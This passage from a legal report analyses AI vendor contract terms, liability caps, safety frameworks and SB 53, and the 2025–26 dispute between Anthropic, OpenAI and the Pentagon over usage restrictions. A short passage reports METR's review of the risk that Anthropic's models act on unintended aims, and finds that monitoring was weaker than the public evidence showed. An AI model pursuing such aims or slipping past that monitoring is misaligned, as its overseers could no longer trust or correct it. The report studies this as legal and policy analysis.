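The bank in the earlier example paid $2 million a year and lost $50 million, including $40 million in repayments to customers and $1 million in wasted fees. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all exclude consequential damages and cap liability at a year's fees, but their exceptions differ. The table assumes that the bank has proved the breach named in each row and that the company was not grossly negligent.

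| Terms and breach | Are consequential losses excluded? | Does the cap apply? | Most the bank recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, any breach | Yes | Yes | $1 million or $2 million |
| OpenAI (May 2025), breach of its security measures | No | Yes | $2 million |
| SpaceXSI, breach of confidentiality | Yes | No | $1 million or $41 million |

Where there are two figures, the higher one applies if a judge treats the repayments as direct losses. A SpaceXSI customer would be in the same position as LMT was against Silverpop. OpenAI's exception lets the customer claim lost profits, but at these sums the cap makes it almost worthless.

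Neither limit in OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's terms applies to gross negligence. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, so a customer would have to look for one in the governing law, which for most customers is California's. California does not let a company contract out of liability for wilful injury. OpenAI's newer agreement, dated January 2026, keeps the exclusion, the twelve-month cap and compulsory arbitration, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms. ConductAtlas also lists a cap of twelve months' fees for Google Cloud.

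Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to arbitration. SpaceXSI sends them to the courts of Wichita County, Texas, so a public ruling on what "industry standards" require of an AI company's security is more likely to come from those courts.

### How typical these terms are

Published figures on AI vendors' contracts often trace back to Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*. Olga Mack is an affiliate of CodeX, Stanford University's centre for law and computing. Her data came from TermScout, a company that rates contracts for fairness. She compared AI vendors with sellers of ordinary online software:

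| Share of vendors whose contracts | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

Mack calls the AI contracts "a sampling" without saying how many there were. All her percentages for AI vendors would fit a sample as small as 24 contracts, where 17% is four contracts. In a sample that small, the seven-point difference in caps could easily be chance. The difference in documentation warranties is large enough to take more seriously, though it still depends on which vendors she picked.

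The figures have also changed as others repeated them. *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines*, a guide for in-house lawyers, reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's subscription fee, citing a law firm. Mack's 88% is the share of vendors with a cap of any size. The developers discussed here cap theirs at a year's fees.

On Mack's figures, the leading developers offer more than most AI vendors. Anthropic promises to comply with applicable laws, and OpenAI and SpaceXSI give a documentation warranty. Large customers can negotiate for more, as the US military has. An article in the National Law Review suggests asking the vendor to cover losses from biased or inaccurate outputs, partly because a refusal can lead to a discussion about duties to detect errors or keep a person involved.

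### The candidates for an industry standard

If the bank obtained the specimen clause, its lawyers would look for a document that shows what the industry expects and would find at least six.

| Candidate | Who wrote it | How specific it is | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Each company, for itself | Many name dangerous abilities, but they often describe safeguards in general words | California law makes large developers comply with their own |
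| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Independent experts, at the European Commission's invitation | Requires measurable levels of risk, which the developer chooses | Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind it in the EU's AI Act are binding |
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | NIST, the US standards agency | Sets out steps for managing risk, with no required level of safety | No |
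| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Two international standards bodies | Sets requirements for a company's management system | Only if a company or contract adopts it |
| SB 53 (2025) | California's legislature | Lists topics that a framework must cover | Yes, with penalties that only the attorney general can seek |
| Minimum controls under the White House Accord | The White House and AI companies agreed the Accord | Due by 31 January 2027 | The Accord is voluntary |

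NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 would help the bank least. NIST asks an organisation to govern, map, measure and manage its risks, but lets it decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for policies, risk assessments and regular improvement, and an outside auditor can certify that a company has them. The Provider could satisfy either and still release a model with weak filters, much as Ocean Bank misused software that complied with official guidance. But if the Provider had never assessed the Model's risks, either document would help show how far it was from ordinary practice.

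The EU Code is more concrete. One of its measures, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires signatories to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. An arbitrator could check whether a signatory had done that. But two signatories could set very different levels and both comply, so the arbitrator could not use the Code to judge which levels were reasonable.

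The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. If all six then adopt the same minimum controls, the bank will have much better evidence of a common practice than it has now. The Provider would also have a better defence, because it could argue that it had met the only standard the industry had agreed on. The specimen clause doesn't specify whether industry standards are a minimum, as they were at Robin Rigg, or the Provider's whole duty.

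### Whether the frameworks agree

Of the standards a court could use, only developers' own safety frameworks deal in any detail with what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR's comparison of the frameworks is the obvious starting point for an expert witness, though METR has an interest in the idea's success.

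All twelve companies describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing that does not underestimate what the model can do.

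A Provider with no safeguards for dangerous abilities would therefore stand out from its peers. The bank would have a weaker case if the Provider's only fault was careless testing. Five of the twelve frameworks contain no such commitment on testing, and under wording like FERC's definition of Good Utility Practice, a court could treat those five companies as the "significant portion" of the industry whose practice excuses the Provider. The count also covers only written commitments. Some of the five may test more thoroughly than companies that made the promise, and an outsider would struggle to find out.

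The frameworks differ more in their details. Most of the companies treat help with biological weapons as a threshold, but METR's extracts show them measuring it in different ways:

- Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- OpenAI looks for "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021.
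- Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI.
- Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" the threat.

These baselines can lead to different results for the same model. Suppose a new model is as helpful to a novice as several models already on sale. It could cross OpenAI's threshold, because nothing like it was available in 2021. It might not cross Meta's, because the novice could already get the same help elsewhere. An expert could truthfully testify that developers watch for this danger, but could not name the point at which the industry treats a model as dangerous.

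The promised safeguards are often as vague as the specimen clause. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, Amazon to apply "appropriate safeguards" and Anthropic to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". These passages would not help a judge decide what "appropriate" means. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and xAI, the company behind Grok, relied more on numerical tests. But xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. That wording leaves xAI free to choose whether to use them, and a contractual promise that leaves the promisor such a choice is illusory.

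The frameworks would also not cover the bank's problem. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, and a fraud that tricks a chatbot into revealing account details is too small to count. The bank would do better to rely on data security standards, but it would have to persuade the judge that these are "industry standards" for a model's behaviour as well as for its servers.

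### Standards that move

A framework is also hard to measure a promise against because the company that wrote it can change it. METR's comparison covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but DataRobot's *AI Policy*, which lists the safety documents of the developers whose models DataRobot builds on, already refers to version 3. If the bank's claim concerned a model released between the two versions, the parties might first have to argue about which one to use.

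Some changes have loosened the commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions limit OpenAI's discretion, and a public announcement would give claimants useful evidence. But if every developer adopted a similar provision, one careless release could lower the standard across the industry.

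The provision may be a sensible policy for OpenAI. A company that keeps strict safeguards while its rivals drop theirs may lose customers without making anyone safer, since the dangerous product is available anyway. But for a customer that wanted industry standards to protect it, the protection weakens just when the industry becomes more dangerous.

Even detailed public evidence can leave experts unsure whether a company's safeguards are adequate. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out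 misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In a contract claim, the review could help either side. A customer could cite it as evidence of inadequate safeguards, but would have no loss to claim for because the catastrophe had not happened. Anthropic could reply that its conclusion was probably correct and that the specimen clause requires reasonable safeguards, not certainty. The withheld examples matter more for proof. If the public evidence made the monitoring look better than it was, a customer's expert who had only that evidence would probably judge the monitoring too favourably. The customer would need disclosure from the company, and Shell twice failed to get disclosure through its arbitrators.

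### Do voluntary standards already have legal weight?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about documents like these. It argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law, because American courts ask whether conduct was reasonable, not just whether it was common. NIST's framework could therefore matter in court even though nobody has to follow it.

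Kierans and colleagues rely mainly on *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs without radios, which supports only part of their argument. The case lets a judge demand more than the industry does, but it does not require a judge to adopt what a standards body recommends, because Hand was not enforcing a published standard. American courts do accept voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, so Kierans and colleagues are more accurate when they write of "potential legal weight". They also want NIST to strengthen its framework, for example by requiring companies to record how they traded one risk against another, so the present version may not carry much weight even as evidence.

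In contract, a standard's weight depends on what the parties wrote. The specimen clause mentions industry standards, so the bank can prove a breach by showing that a standard exists and that the Provider fell below it. This puts the bank in a better position than a claimant in negligence. It would be worse off under Anthropic's ordinary terms, which list the documents that make up the whole agreement, such as the usage policy and the pricing page, and leave out Anthropic's safety framework. Even a customer that read the framework before signing could not treat it as a contractual promise.

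That customer would probably gain little by suing in negligence instead. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both apply their liability limits to tort claims, and the economic loss rule may block such claims anyway. Kierans and colleagues' argument is most useful to people outside the contract, such as someone injured in an attack planned with a model's help, because they have not agreed to a liability cap.

Kierans and colleagues also draw on nuclear energy, where operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties. They think AI companies should likewise stay responsible when others misuse their models. The standard commercial terms instead make customers responsible for what their users do. A judge could uphold those terms between the developer and its customer and still hold the developer liable to an injured outsider who never agreed to them.

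### A framework that state law makes binding

California's SB 53 may give customers a way to turn a voluntary safety framework into a contractual duty. Since January 2026, the law has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company still chooses most of what its framework contains, but must by law follow it. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

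Anthropic promises its customers that it will comply with all laws applicable to its provision of the services. A customer could rely on that promise if Anthropic released a model without the safeguards that its framework required, because the release would break SB 53 and therefore also the contract. The customer would not need to prove what the industry does, because the court would measure Anthropic's conduct against its own framework.

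Anthropic could point out that the legislature let only the attorney general seek penalties, and that in *Astra* the US Supreme Court refused to let a county enforce a statutory duty by suing on a contract that merely repeated it. But unlike the customer here, the county was not a party to the contract. Anthropic could also argue that SB 53 regulates how companies develop models, not how they provide services, although a rule about when to release a model seems to concern both. It is hard to predict which side would win.

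The customer's loss would also have to fall within the statute. SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bank's $50 million fraud is well below those thresholds. If a customer did suffer a loss in such a catastrophe, the cap of twelve months' fees would be very small compared with that loss.

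Anthropic's terms also have each side warrant that performing the contract will not violate any of its "corporate rules". The drafters probably meant bylaws and board approvals, and a judge would probably read the phrase that way. But a framework that a company has adopted and must by law obey is arguably a corporate rule too. On that reading, a customer could claim breach of warranty if Anthropic supplied it with a model that should not have been released under the framework.

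Both arguments may be more useful for getting out of a contract than for getting money. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer can end the contract for a material breach that Anthropic fails to cure within 30 days, but the customer can also leave at any time without giving a reason. The arguments would matter more to a customer whose negotiated contract required several years of minimum payments and didn't let it leave early without a reason.

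## What happened when AI safety terms were negotiated with the US military?

The best-documented negotiation over AI safety terms took place in the winter of 2025–26 between AI developers and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The developers wanted clauses restricting how the customer could use their models, and the customer wanted as few restrictions as possible, which reversed the usual positions. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's wording and lost the business. OpenAI accepted a version of it and published the main clauses, which are about as vague as the specimen clause.

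### From prototypes to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to build tools for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of documents the news site obtained by suing the government.

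The military was already using Claude by then. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than commercial customers had. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit Anthropic later brought.

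During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. His AI strategy memo required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

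Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He offered to help the military move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

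Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media, adding that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks the same day and published the main clauses on 28 February. OpenAI announced extra wording on 2 March after a backlash from users and employees of both OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later acknowledged that the deal was "rushed".

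### OpenAI's published wording

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a sentence that lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Each use must also fit applicable law, the Pentagon's "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Requiring uses to fit applicable law adds nothing to "lawful". Operational requirements are the Pentagon's own needs, so they are more likely to justify a use than to rule one out.

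"Well-established safety and oversight protocols" could mean more, but the published text does not name any. Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld of Answer.AI, an AI company, think none exist yet and that the military could write its own. That is probably too strong, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before approving it for use. A new protocol would also not be "well-established", so the Pentagon might not be able to replace an inconvenient one and rely on the new version immediately. Johnson & Johnson lost in Delaware partly because the contract measured its efforts against its existing practice, but that contract identified which products to use for the comparison. Here a judge would have to choose among the Pentagon's many procedures and, if none fitted, might ignore the phrase, as the English court ignored "the usual conditions of acceptance" in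 *Nicolene*.

The sentence about weapons provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only in "any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract therefore forbids only what some other rule already forbids, and the Pentagon, which is the customer, writes the Department policy. The promise is not quite illusory, because the Pentagon cannot rewrite a statute and would have to change its policy before acting against it. But the most important existing rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so one vague standard depends on another. The word "independently" narrows the promise further. If the system chose targets and an officer had a few seconds to approve each one, the Pentagon could say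 that the officer was directing the weapon.

The February text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That left room for monitoring under even slight constraints, and arguably for the use of personal data bought from brokers, which the Pentagon might not regard as private. The March amendment addressed purchased data. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", and records that the Pentagon understands this to cover deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information. This is the most precise of the published terms. A judge with access to the evidence could determine whether an office had used the system to track Americans through purchased location data without having to decide what was reasonable.

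The word "intentionally" weakens that protection. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map the contacts of a foreign suspect, and it returns profiles of 40 Americans who have written to him. The analyst did not set out to watch any of them. Tillipman points out that the published text does not define "domestic surveillance", so the parties could dispute whether incidental results like these count. In her view, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines the term broadly enough to cover foreseeable incidental results or sets a procedure for handling them.

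The amendment also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws" and a list of those laws. Tillipman reads this as tying the prohibition to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets, so surveillance the Pentagon considers lawful would not break the contract. OpenAI could reasonably reply that, on this reading, the amendment prohibits only what "all lawful purposes" already excluded, and judges try not to treat a negotiated term as meaningless. The published text supports either reading.

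OpenAI also says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. A limit on who may use a system is much easier to check than a limit on what they may use it for. However, OpenAI describes this commitment as an assurance, and the contract language it quotes does not include it.

### Can a contract freeze the law?

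If the contract forbids only what law and policy forbid, the government could loosen it by changing either. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its systems must stay within those standards even if the rules change. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, wrote on X that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

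Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the contract language OpenAI published does not fix the law as it stood at signing. One reason is that a contract for "all lawful purposes" naturally refers to what is lawful when someone uses the system. Parties who want the law at signing to govern use an express term called a freezing or stabilisation clause, mostly in international investment agreements. Such clauses would be unnecessary if ordinary references to law already had that effect. OpenAI published no such clause, and its private intention does not replace one because courts look for the objective meaning of the words.

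OpenAI's best evidence is the contract's reference to Directive 3000.09, because it includes the directive's date, 25 January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld call the sentence citing the directive a statement of fact that creates no obligation. A judge might disagree, since the sentence requires that any use in autonomous weapons "must undergo" testing, and a date would be pointless if the parties meant whatever version was in force. But that sentence covers only testing. The promise about human control is in the previous sentence, which gives no date for the "Department policy" it refers to.

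Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the government could not have agreed to freeze the law anyway. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given a couple free travel for life to settle an injury claim, and Congress later prohibited free passes. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the settlement. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that rescued failing ones, and Congress later abolished that treatment.

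Howard and Versweyveld are right about OpenAI's wording, but their cases do not show that a well-drafted freezing clause would be worthless. In *Mottley*, Congress prohibited something that the contract allowed, while OpenAI's critics fear that the government will permit something it now forbids. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows, and software licences often contain such promises. A promise by the Pentagon to keep to the 2023 directive would not stop Congress from legislating. In *Winstar*, the savings banks won because the government, though free to change the law, had to pay for breaking its promise. Howard and Versweyveld acknowledge that damages may still be owed.

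Even under *Winstar*, OpenAI might recover almost nothing in damages. The savings banks in that case lost a great deal of money when the accounting rules changed, whereas OpenAI would lose little or nothing if a change of policy let the Pentagon use its models in new ways.

### Safeguards in the software

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the service than on the contract's wording. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety software on them, and OpenAI engineers with security clearance work alongside the users. OpenAI says this lets it check independently whether the Pentagon has crossed OpenAI's red lines. It also says that autonomous weapons would need models running on the weapon, which the contract does not permit. It therefore claims that the contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

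Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Gov were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the military was using the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A company in that position could not prove, or even suspect, a breach of its usage policy.

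Software can refuse a request before any harm happens, which a contract clause cannot do, but the contract determines whether OpenAI is allowed to refuse. Tillipman asks which term prevails if the safety software blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the software, while the Pentagon has a right to all lawful uses and a policy of preferring models without such constraints. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That hope depends on OpenAI's commercial bargaining power, which would weaken if a rival offered an equally good model that refused less. Altman expected at least one rival to do so.

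The cloud restriction alone also would not prevent a model from selecting targets for weapons, because a model in a data centre could send the targets to a weapon over a network if the connection was good enough. OpenAI's safety software might block this.

### The disputed documents

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) reported on a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, that required the company to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, recorded OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

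OpenAI says that it rejected this wording when the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, and that the Pentagon then removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

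The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it reported the denials in full. They are specific and may well be correct, though the lawyer's change of position is a reason to wait for the signed text before believing either version. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon wanted the term, which is like a vague safety clause except that it restricts the supplier instead of the customer. "Minimal" gives no number, so a supplier bound by it would have had to defend each refusal as unavoidable.

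OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it and the entire "System Oversight" section. That section could explain what the "well-established" protocols are and what OpenAI may do when it sees a violation, or it could undercut the published clauses. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the contracts covering their classified work.

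### Suing the government over a breach

If OpenAI discovered that a military office had used its system to monitor American protesters, it could argue that this breached the March amendment, even on its narrowest reading. The first difficulty it would face is the remedy.

Tillipman explains that enforcement depends on the type of contract. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which provides standard clauses and a disputes procedure under the Contract Disputes Act. A contractor in a dispute must usually keep working and claim money later, and the government can end the contract whenever it finds this convenient. The Pentagon can also use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside both the regulation and the Act, so the parties have only the dispute terms they negotiate. Tillipman says Anthropic's July 2025 prototype deal was an agreement of this kind. OpenAI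 did not say in February which type it had signed, but The Intercept's documents show that the February terms amended OpenAI's own prototype deal, so it is probably the same type. The dispute terms in OpenAI's deal remain unpublished.

Under either type, OpenAI would have little to claim, because the Pentagon would have paid OpenAI's fees and the harm would have fallen on the protesters. Federal law generally lets a contractor sue the government for money but not for an order to perform the contract. The protesters could not easily sue on the contract because they were not parties to it. They could rely on the Fourth Amendment, which applies regardless of the contract, but they would first have to find out about the monitoring.

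OpenAI says that it could end the contract if the government broke it. Tillipman replies that termination would come after the surveillance had happened and would also cut off legitimate users. She adds that it might not work, citing a *Washington Post* report that commanders in the Iran war had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

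Subcontracting further complicates enforcement. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, so the restrictions there depended partly on a commercial agreement between Anthropic and Palantir. A developer in that position may have a claim only against its business partner, which may have done nothing wrong.

### The Pentagon's case against vendor vetoes

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a memo of 2 March that terms restricting the military beyond the law would give Anthropic an "operational veto". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line.

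The argument has some force, particularly where the terms are vague. "Mass surveillance" is open to interpretation too, and no court could rule on its meaning in the middle of an operation. Whoever interprets the term at that moment in effect decides what happens. An army has good reason not to leave that decision to a supplier's lawyers, who answer to shareholders and may know nothing of the circumstances. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

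Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Michael's first statement to the court had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. On the record before Lin, Anthropic's supposed veto was a written promise that the company had no means of enforcing once the military was using the model.

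OpenAI, by contrast, says that it can block requests as they arrive, which means the Pentagon accepted the supplier with more practical control over its operations. Tillipman thinks this happened because the two companies disagreed with the Pentagon about different things. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it could interpret and enforce itself, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. On that account, the Pentagon objected to a supplier having the final say over what the contract meant, but could tolerate some software blocking that it might later negotiate away.

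The government may extend this approach beyond the military. Tillipman reported in March 2026 that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a clause requiring suppliers to allow any lawful government purpose. The draft also barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Under such a clause, a usage policy stricter than the law would not bind a civilian agency, and a safety filter that enforced the policy could put the supplier in breach.

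### Two rulings on Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The courts reviewed whether the government could lawfully exclude a supplier for insisting on safety clauses, and neither had to interpret such a clause or decide whether anyone had broken one.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
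|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Does a supplier need a hostile purpose? | Yes | No |
| Constitutional claims | Anthropic won on free speech and due process | Anthropic lost |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, including any real consideration of less drastic measures, and that the official reasons looked like a pretext. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about new contract language, saying "we are very close here". The government conceded that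 no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

The ruling protected Anthropic's right to ask for safety terms and to complain publicly about the response, but it did not entitle Anthropic to the terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers in ordering agencies to stop using Claude, but held that several agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying out his order.

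The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Judge Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

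Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the main steps of the reasoning. The Act defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

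Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the Act to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

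If Henderson's objection describes the majority's rule correctly, the easier a safety restriction is to enforce, the stronger the case for excluding the supplier that wants it. A supplier would not risk exclusion over a vague restriction that the government interprets for itself. The majority did not declare usage restrictions void or illegal, and a company can still offer the Pentagon whatever terms it likes. But insisting on those terms may cost the company far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company told Lin that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

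The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of differently worded statutes, but they are harder to reconcile on the constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out under the second statute, whatever happens to the designation that Lin rejected. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

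Meanwhile, the government has kept dealing with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The government evidently still wanted Anthropic's models, which gave the company some bargaining power that its contract had not provided.

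## Which drafting choices make an open safety clause constrain behaviour?

The Pentagon and OpenAI both had capable lawyers, yet the main terms OpenAI published are vague. Businesses often choose loose wording on purpose, and their reasons affect which tighter safety clauses a developer is likely to accept.

### Why careful parties choose vague terms

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) applies Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards to contracts. A vague term costs the parties more only if they go to court, where the judge has to choose a measure and then apply it. Suppose the bank and the Provider would spend $60,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time agreeing a testing schedule, and a trial over what testing was "reasonable" would cost them an extra $400,000. If the chance of a trial is 10%, the vague term has an expected cost of $40,000 and is cheaper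 than the schedule. If the chance is 20%, its expected cost is $80,000, so they should write the schedule.

A court does not have to be very accurate for a term to constrain behaviour. In Scott and Triantis's example, a premium veneer on a widget is worth $400 more to the buyer and costs the seller $200 more to make, and the contract sets damages at $400 if the seller uses the ordinary veneer. The court holds her liable 75% of the time if she uses the ordinary veneer and slightly less than 25% of the time if she uses the premium one. Her expected damages are therefore $300 with the ordinary veneer and slightly less than $100 with the premium one. The difference is more than the $200 she would save by cheating, so she uses the premium veneer. If the two chances were less than 50 percentage points apart, she would cheat. Similarly, the Provider's decision about an expensive safeguard depends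 on how much more likely it is to pay damages if it leaves the safeguard out.

Vague terms are also harder to game. Scott and Triantis give an example from baseball, where teams rarely pay a player for each home run because he might try to hit one when the team needed something else. Bonuses more often depend on a general honour, such as selection for the All-Star team. Similarly, a Provider that only had to pass one named test could train the Model for that test. But Scott and Triantis accept that a court's hindsight helps less when the promisor has to act before the uncertainty is resolved. The Provider is in that position because it has to choose its safeguards before anyone knows how people will misuse the Model.

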